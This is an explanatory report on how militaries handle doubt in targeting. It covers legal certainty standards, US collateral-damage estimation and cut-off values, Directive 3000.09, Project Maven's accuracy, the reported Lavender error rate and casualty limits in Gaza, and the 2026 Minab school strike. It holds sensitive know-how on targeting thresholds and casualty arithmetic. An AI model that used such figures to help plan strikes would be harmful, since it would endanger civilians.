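The law of armed conflict requires commanders to check their targets and to hold fire in some cases of doubt, but no treaty sets a minimum probability that they have the right target. Governments add stricter rules, usually in words such as "reasonable certainty". The best-known numerical limit in American practice applies instead to the number of bystanders a strike is likely to kill.

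### What the law requires

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but lawyers widely regard its main targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

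An attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. A similar presumption protects schools, homes and other objects that normally serve civilians. Planners must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Governments and lawyers disagree about how much doubt matters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, wrote in its 1987 commentary on the protocol that even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information. When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon for years denied in its law-of-war manual that customary law contained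 such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A commander who is 85 per cent sure of a target could not tell from any of these texts whether that is enough.

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test in 2003 to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it also means a civilian's death does not by itself prove that an attack was unlawful. A conviction for the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent and knowledge, so an officer who was careless but sincerely believed the target was military would probably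 not be convicted. American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, that covers negligence.

What counts as feasible depends on the time and resources available. A soldier under fire may have seconds to decide, while someone planning a strike on a fixed building can usually look for recent pictures of it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. Outdated records also appear to have led to the American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. The people who chose these targets may have felt certain. If so, a rule based only on their confidence would not have stopped them.

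### Should the law name a number?

The legal scholar Adil Haque has made the best-known case for a minimum level of certainty. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he asks how certain a soldier must be that someone is a combatant, and how much risk soldiers must accept to avoid killing civilians by mistake. He describes a "Balancing Approach", common among leading states and military lawyers, in which the required certainty and the required risk both depend on the military and humanitarian stakes.

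Balancing harms under the cost rule described earlier can allow a commander to kill someone who is far more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. Suppose the commander counts a civilian's death and a comrade's death equally, and believes that a fighter who gets away will kill three comrades. The commander may then strike if the chance that the target is a fighter exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If the fighter would kill nine, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

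Haque objects that balancing ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He proposes a minimum level of certainty that soldiers must reach before using deadly force, however high the stakes. In his view, they must reasonably believe that the target is a combatant.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, argues that relying on soldiers' beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It proposes the civil courts' standard instead, under which the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to setting a percentage. It is a low standard for killing someone, because if an army were only just over 50 per cent sure of each target, almost half the people it killed would be civilians.

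Many military lawyers oppose a fixed threshold. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) criticise treating certainty as a single line that a target is either above or below, and prefer to ask what is reasonable in the circumstances. A threshold strict enough for a planned strike on a house might prevent a patrol from returning fire, while one loose enough for the patrol would excuse planners who could have waited a day for better information. Much military evidence is also hard to express as a probability, since an informant's tip or a blurred video does not come with an error rate.

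These objections are persuasive for human judgement, because a commander can form a reasonable belief without stating a probability. But software that flags people needs a numerical threshold. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, writes that the right threshold for facial recognition depends on how controlled and how sensitive the setting is, and on whether a person supervises the system. The law gives whoever sets that threshold no starting figure.

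An army cannot convert a legal standard into a fixed software setting, because the share of men who are fighters differs from place to place. If a program flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians, and half the men in an area are fighters, a man it flags has a 95 per cent chance of being a fighter. If only 1 man in 50 is a fighter, the chance is 27 per cent, which doesn't meet even the more-likely-than-not standard. The army would then have to raise the threshold or demand other evidence, but it would need an estimate of how many fighters live there to know that.

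### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

American forces turn the law into rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. These usually require positive identification of a target. The card the US command issued to ground troops before the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined this as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who were not that certain had to ask the next higher commander for a decision.

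For planned strikes, analysts build a file on each target before a commander approves it. Failures of "due diligence" in this work can set back American strategy, according to a 2016 Pentagon manual described in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016). Military lawyers also review the proposed targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer given the same outdated information as everyone else will not find the mistake.

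In 2013 President Barack Obama introduced a stricter rule for counter-terrorism strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", such as those in Yemen and Somalia. It required near certainty both that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any civilians. Donald Trump's 2017 rules reportedly lowered the first requirement to reasonable certainty and kept the second, with exceptions. Joe Biden restored both in 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that the second Trump administration had loosened the rules again.

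A president can also keep the standard but change where it applies. In 2016, during a campaign against Islamic State, the Obama administration treated the Libyan city of Sirte as an area of active hostilities, so the near-certainty rule did not apply to strikes there. The following year the Trump administration did the same with parts of Yemen and Somalia.

None of these rules puts a percentage on either phrase, so officers may interpret the phrases differently, as judges do with proof beyond reasonable doubt. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. General Kenneth McKenzie, who was responsible for the strike, said his forces had acted on reasonable certainty.

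### How many bystanders may a strike be expected to kill?

A commander can be sure of the target and still not know who else is nearby. American planners deal with this through collateral damage estimation, a procedure the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction. Planners first confirm the target and check whether civilians or civilian buildings lie within the weapon's hazard area. If any do, planners look for a way to keep them outside it, such as using a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack.

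If that fails, they estimate casualties from the floor area the weapon would affect, the number of people likely to be there at that time of day, and the share of them who would become casualties. In an invented example, a bomb affects 400 square metres of flats. If the tables assume three people per 100 square metres at night and half of them become casualties, the estimate is 400 ÷ 100 × 3 × 0.5, or six. If the tables assume one person per 100 square metres by day, the estimate is two. These estimates are accurate only if the assumed number of people at home is, and in wartime a flat may be empty or hold three families.

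Commanders then compare the estimate with a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate is above the limit, the strike needs approval from a higher authority. A strike below it may still be unlawful, because the expected harm can be excessive for a minor target. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon in 2003, later said that the limit for the invasion of Iraq was 30, and that strikes above it went to the defence secretary or the president. USA Today reported in 2016 that in some areas American rules for fighting Islamic State allowed strikes expected to cause up to ten civilian casualties. Israeli forces reportedly allowed higher numbers after October 2023.

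These limits do little to prevent mistakes about the target itself. In *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch found that all 50 acknowledged American strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion missed the person they were meant to kill. Planners had located many of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. A casualty estimate could be correct for the building that was hit even if the leader was somewhere else.

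Doubt about a target's identity adds to the civilian deaths expected from a strike. Suppose a commander is 80 per cent sure that a man in a house is a fighter and expects the strike to kill him and two bystanders. The collateral damage estimate is two, but the 20 per cent chance that the man is a civilian raises the expected number of civilian deaths to 2.2. If he is a civilian, the strike kills three civilians for no military gain. Waiting until he drives off alone might reduce the expected bystander deaths to zero, but it would not make the commander any surer who he is.

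The American military's own records suggest that misidentification has caused most civilian casualties. Gregory McNeal's *The US Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* (2011) reported that failed positive identification accounted for 70 per cent of them, weapon malfunctions for 22 per cent, and deliberate decisions that the military advantage justified the harm for only 8 per cent. These figures cover only the incidents the military knew about. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq from 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times the official one, according to Just Security. Some of the dead had been near a genuine target, but many seem to have died because flawed or old intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters.

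| Standard | What it governs | Who sets it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of civilian status | Doubt about the target | States, through treaties and custom | Slowly, though governments can adopt their own readings |
| Positive identification | Doubt about the target | Senior civilian and military leaders, in rules of engagement | New orders; lower commanders can usually tighten but not loosen them |
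| Near certainty outside war zones | Doubt about the target, and harm to bystanders | The president | A new policy, or a new list of areas where it applies |
| Casualty cut-off value | Harm to bystanders | The president, the defence secretary or a commander they authorise | New orders, often secret |

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover software that recommends targets?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls readily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive is meant to minimise failures and their consequences, but it sets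 no maximum failure rate.

It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, without a person approving each shot. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

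Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or how certain the identification must be.

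The directive's rules cover weapon systems, including a drone that picks out possible targets for its operator, but they do not clearly cover a separate program that sends a list of names or buildings to a headquarters. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that software which selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

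The Senate's version of the bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to meet standards for testing, human supervision and record-keeping. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check that they do (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill had not become law by October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to add safeguards.

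On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision might shorten testing or weaken human judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent this (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a revised text by early December. It must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so members of Congress may learn of a new version before the public does.

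### How accurate is Project Maven?

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to find objects such as vehicles in drone and satellite pictures. Bloomberg published the best-known figures on its accuracy in February 2024. Human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in poor conditions such as snow.

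The figures do not show how often Maven's flags were wrong. If 60 per cent means that the software found 60 of every 100 tanks, the share of wrong flags depends on how many other objects it labelled as tanks. If it also labelled 10 lorries as tanks, 14 per cent of its flags were wrong; if it labelled 240, 80 per cent were. If 60 per cent instead means the share of flags that were right, then 40 per cent were wrong, and nobody outside the programme can tell how many tanks the software missed.

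An army might reasonably use software that is less accurate than its analysts if it is faster. If Maven searches 1,000 pictures with one tank in each in the time an analyst takes to search 100, it finds 600 tanks and the analyst finds 84. An analyst can then check what the software flags, though not the 400 tanks it misses. Recognising a tank is also easier than establishing a person's legal status. A picture may show a man with a rifle beside a house, but not whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his home.

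The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, has spread much further since those tests. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The current software may be much better than the version Bloomberg described, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures that would let outsiders confirm it.

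### The Red Cross and the governments that use these tools

The ICRC wants people to keep control over decisions that endanger life. In 2021 it urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It accepts that armed forces may use AI to support decisions, provided the AI does not replace the judgement the law requires of commanders. A commander who approves an AI recommendation without being able to question it has arguably not done everything feasible to verify the target.

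The United States replies that the same technology can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that AI could make commanders more aware of civilians on the battlefield, improve their estimates of a strike's effects and help weapons hit the intended target. Israel defends its systems by saying that they only assist people. According to Andersin, its army says that commanders make the final decision to attack.

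The American argument is plausible, since misidentification by people has caused many civilian deaths. To test it, an army would need to compare, with and without the software, how often targets turn out to be civilians, in similar places and with the same time for checking. No government is known to have published such a comparison. Israel's argument depends on how much time and information the commander has, because someone who sees only a name and a score can add little to the software's output.

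## What is known about the 10 per cent error rate reported in Gaza?

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers say that about one in ten people marked as militants in Gaza by a program called Lavender were not militants. Six officers described the program to the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024) appeared that April in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israeli military denies that Lavender selects targets and does not appear to have published an error rate for it.

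### How the program scored people

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Three people gave The Washington Post a similar account for a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. They said a person's score could rise if that person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone number and address, or appeared in Hamas files.

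The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak calls Lavender's method positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software data on some confirmed militants and on everyone else, without telling it who in the larger group is a civilian. The software then scores people by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants. These data cannot be used to measure how often the software is wrong about civilians, because nobody has established who the civilians are. Measuring that requires someone to check flagged people by hand.

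The 10 per cent figure does not cover another program, Habsora or "the Gospel", which suggests buildings and other objects as targets instead of people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. The military announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, according to the Post.

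### A check of several hundred names

Abraham's sources said that officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified 90 per cent of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its general use. After that, the sources said, officers were to treat Lavender's selection of a person much like an order, and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

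The 10 per cent figure is a false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. It cannot be a false positive rate, because wrongly flagging 10 per cent of Gaza's civilians would have put more than 200,000 people on Lavender's list, and the sources say the list held 37,000 at its longest. If 10 per cent of that list, or 3,700 people, were civilians, the false positive rate was below 0.2 per cent. The sources mention no check of people who scored below the threshold, so the share of militants that the software missed is unknown.

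It is also unclear what the checkers counted as an error. Abraham writes in one place that they tested for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10 per cent of the targets did not belong to its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A checker who looked only for affiliation would have recorded a civil defence worker as a correct match, although the law generally treats such workers as civilians. If the checkers used that test, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were civilians.

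The sources did not give the exact size of the sample, the threshold in use when staff drew it, or the evidence the checkers used. If the checkers used the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since if the sample held 300 names, a finding of 90 per cent accuracy would be consistent with a true error rate of about 7 to 14 per cent.

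Abraham's sources attribute the approval only to "the army". The public does not know which officer accepted the 10 per cent error rate, or whether anyone had set a limit before seeing the result.

Two of the officers defended the decision. One said that checking every junior militant would take too much time and manpower in a war, so the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. The other, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s argument is a version of the claim that software need only do better than people. It may be right, but nobody has published an error rate for soldiers in that state or for the slower method that Lavender replaced.

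### Would 37,000 marked people mean 3,700 mistakes?

Applying the 10 per cent error rate to a list of 37,000 people gives 3,700 errors, but this estimate holds only if the sample was representative of the whole list and the checkers judged it correctly. B. told Abraham that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number kept changing with the threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative. Staff may therefore have drawn the sample from a shorter list of people with higher scores.

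Suppose the list held 20,000 names when the sample was taken, and 2,000 of them were wrong. If 17,000 people with lower scores were later added, and 40 per cent of those were mistakes, the full list would contain 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 mistakes, or 24 per cent, even though the sample's 10 per cent was correct when it was taken. The error rate among people the army attacked could also have been lower than 10 per cent, if analysts removed some of the wrong names first.

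The number of people wrongly marked differs from the number wrongly killed because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The sources disagree about how long it attacked junior militants in large numbers. One officer said these attacks lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, many of them happened before the army approved the general use of Lavender. Another said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its home-tracking software a few weeks later, around the time ground troops entered Gaza.

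A check of names would also miss some fatal mistakes, because the name on the list could belong to a real militant while the man the army bombed was someone else. B. said that most of Lavender's errors occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

### Demand for targets

B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his colleagues to produce more. He is the only source for the changes in the threshold, but others also describe pressure to produce targets. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, cites 11 officers and officials who said the air force had gone through much of its list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged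 to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

Some of the pressure for more targets may have come from senior leaders. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical analysis, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion two days into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had struck 15,000. This makes B.'s account more plausible but does not prove that anyone ordered a lower threshold for Lavender.

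If B. is right, the size of the army's list in Gaza depended on how many people it wanted to attack. This resembles the capacity rule in Philadelphia, where the probation department flagged as many people as its staff could supervise. The share of wrong names would rise each time the army lowered the threshold, and the original sample would not show the increase.

Junior officers could also decide how many people to pursue. One source told Abraham that he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that nobody at a high level had made such decisions.

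According to B., the army also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative at times, and the software then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they had trained it partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained this way associates the phone habits of civilian officials with militancy, so it will also mark other civilians with similar habits. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but would not correct that association.

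Part of this account comes from a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a program that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and said the unit had first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.

### Twenty seconds, three minutes or five hours

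B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Other sources told Abraham that this was the only check required for junior militants. It would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

The Post's sources describe a wider range, from three minutes to five hours per target. Two of them said analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all.

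Officers told Kingsley that the checks varied from unit to unit. Some units accepted a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, being listed by Lavender was enough. The error rate after human review therefore probably varied between units too.

Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds per name, 1,850 hours at three minutes, and 185,000 hours at five hours. The Post describes a targeting centre with about 300 soldiers. If they had split the whole list equally, each soldier would have needed about six hours at three minutes per name, or more than 600 hours at five hours per name. Lack of time can explain why the army did not investigate every name fully, but it does not explain a check of only 20 seconds.

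### How many bystanders could each strike endanger?

The evidence on permitted civilian deaths is stronger, because The New York Times reviewed military records and confirmed the orders with officers who knew about them. Kingsley reports that at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack, Israel's military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

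| Date | Order reported by Kingsley |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October 2023 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October 2023 | The military removes the daily limit |
| 5 November 2023 | For low-ranking militants who are no immediate danger to Israeli troops, the limit falls to 10 civilians unless officers obtain special permission |
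| Late January 2024 | Nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10 civilians need special permission, unless the target is one of the most senior Hamas commanders |

Two of Abraham's sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 and 20. B. said that it fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again. This account does not match the dates in the table and may describe one unit's practice. According to both investigations, the military approved strikes on a few senior commanders although it expected the strikes to endanger more than 100 civilians.

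The error rate and the casualty limit each increase the harm done by the other. If 100 strikes each kill the maximum of 20 bystanders and 10 per cent of the targets are wrong, they kill 90 militants and 2,010 civilians, or about 22 civilians for each militant. If a lower threshold raises the share of wrong targets to 24 per cent, the same number of strikes kills 76 militants and 2,024 civilians, or about 27 for each militant. Civilian deaths in strikes that kill no militant rise from 210 to 504. A lower threshold also produces more targets, and each additional strike is allowed to kill up to 20 bystanders. Because 20 was a maximum, the actual number of bystanders killed per strike would often have been lower.

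The army could also exceed the limit without knowing it. Officers often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use in the surrounding area, assuming that the building's residents had fled at the same rate as their neighbours. On 16 November 2023 the military bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that 52 people were sheltering there and that at least 42 died. The army's method would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people. Eleven officers said that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead afterwards, so it could not easily learn how far off its estimates were.

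Targets also moved before they were struck. In one strike on a money changer that month, officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. If 10 per cent of targets are wrong and a fifth of the rest have left before the bomb falls, only 72 strikes in 100 reach a militant.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. In this account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says that an attack cannot be based solely on a person's inclusion in the database. It says an analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it before a commander decides whether to strike. In an earlier statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI that "tries to predict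 whether a person is a terrorist". It also denied approving civilian casualties by category and said it assessed each strike individually.

Much of the military's account describes its rules, while the soldiers describe what their units did, so both may be accurate. The military told Kingsley that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who did so. It also acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the military never intended strikes within its civilian casualty limits to be approved automatically. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

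The accounts conflict on whether Lavender makes predictions. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that the military had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. This is close to the military's description. Abraham's sources and three of the Post's say that Lavender also scored people. A database can contain scores, and the 2023 lecture shows that Unit 8200 had software that produced them. The military's flat denial of any predictive AI is therefore hard to accept.

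The military also told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. It could support that claim by releasing the results of the sample and comparing them with the error rate of analysts who worked without Lavender.

### Doubts inside the intelligence service

Some officers in Unit 8200 had questioned the quality of machine-produced intelligence for years before the war. According to the Post, an internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic-language software failed to recognise important slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not separate those conversations from ones about fruit. Two people said an audit of one language program had found it less accurate than a human officer. Neither finding is about Lavender's scores, although misinterpreted conversations could have fed into other programs.

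Former officials also said that reports to senior commanders did not show which findings came from software and which came from people. A commander who does not know that a name came from Lavender cannot take Lavender's error rate into account, even if the reported figure is correct.

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military who supports the use of AI in war, told the Post that the tools had transformed the pace of targeting but he did not think they had transformed its quality. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, also judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that speed saves lives because destroying the enemy's capabilities sooner shortens a war.

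### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

| Claim | Grade | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 had software that ranked people by likeness to known militants | Documented in a recorded lecture | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Lavender gave people scores | Reported by several sources, to Abraham and the Post | Denied; calls it a database |
| A sample showed 90 per cent accuracy | Reported by several sources, to Abraham only | Gives no error rate |
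| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Reported by four sources, to Abraham only | Denies that a kill list exists |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | Reported by one source | Denies that Lavender generates targets |
| The definition of a militant widened | Reported by two sources | Says that targets must meet the legal definition |
| Some units required little or no checking beyond the target's sex | Reported by several sources, in two investigations | Denied as policy |
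| A check took about 20 seconds | Reported by one source | Says that analysts examine each target independently |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians per strike | Documented in orders that Kingsley reports | Accepts that the rules changed; denies approval by category |

Nearly all the sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether any officers spoke to more than one newspaper. The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on interviews with 24 soldiers. Its directors explain in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they had already published some of the testimony in articles, so the film is not wholly independent confirmation of those articles.

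### Who has examined the matter?

According to Kingsley, a panel appointed by Israel's chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes in December 2024. By then, the military was known to have dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers, and nobody had been charged.

In November 2024 a United Nations special committee on Israeli practices criticised the Israeli military for using AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. According to the Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that the military's digital tools appear to rely on faulty data and rough approximations. None of these bodies is known to have inspected Lavender or the sample behind the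 10 per cent figure.

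## Did the drive for speed weaken checks on American targets in Iran?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American target records still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for more than a decade. In the year before the strike, the Pentagon's leaders had cut most of the staff who worked on protecting civilians and ordered the department to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the mistake comes from anonymous officials and satellite pictures.

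### Orders to move faster

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any of the Pentagon's own rules that slow the delivery of AI, but not requirements that Congress put into law, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth counted test and evaluation among the barriers and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to the Air Force's Air University.

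The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but object that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May, for example, it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff.

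President Trump signed a further memorandum on 5 June, more than three months after the Minab strike. It replaced one of President Biden's and, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), moved the emphasis from cautious governance to speed of adoption. One of its four pillars is "assurance", which means making sure AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work. It does require two government bodies to write policy on the use of AI in national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell. That policy could include an error limit. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum appears to set a maximum error rate for targeting software or specify who should set one.

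The staff cuts came earlier. Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm, ProPublica reports. Their job was to map where civilians lived and worked before an attack, update the list of protected sites, and find out what had gone wrong when civilians died. Critics argued that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. Former staff say that about 90 per cent of the programme disappeared after Hegseth took office in 2025. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one, although the command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to cut its staff by about half.

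### A thousand targets in a day

Central Command planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which then included Anthropic's Claude model. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven also helped choose the weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

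Reviewers could have had more than the 86 seconds per target that a thousand targets in 24 hours implies, because the United States had been listing potential targets in Iran for decades. Planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His assurance does not establish how recently anyone had checked the information those people were given.

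The pressure for targets continued after the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that by July Cooper had told the White House the target list was mostly exhausted. Nobody has reported that Central Command then lowered its standards, as one Israeli officer says his army did in Gaza.

It may be impossible to know how often the software's suggestions were wrong. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about a man killed in American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If Central Command kept no record of which strikes in Iran relied on it either, nobody can compare the targets that software suggested with those that people found.

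### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The Washington Post found that satellite pictures show a wall between the school and the base by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica.

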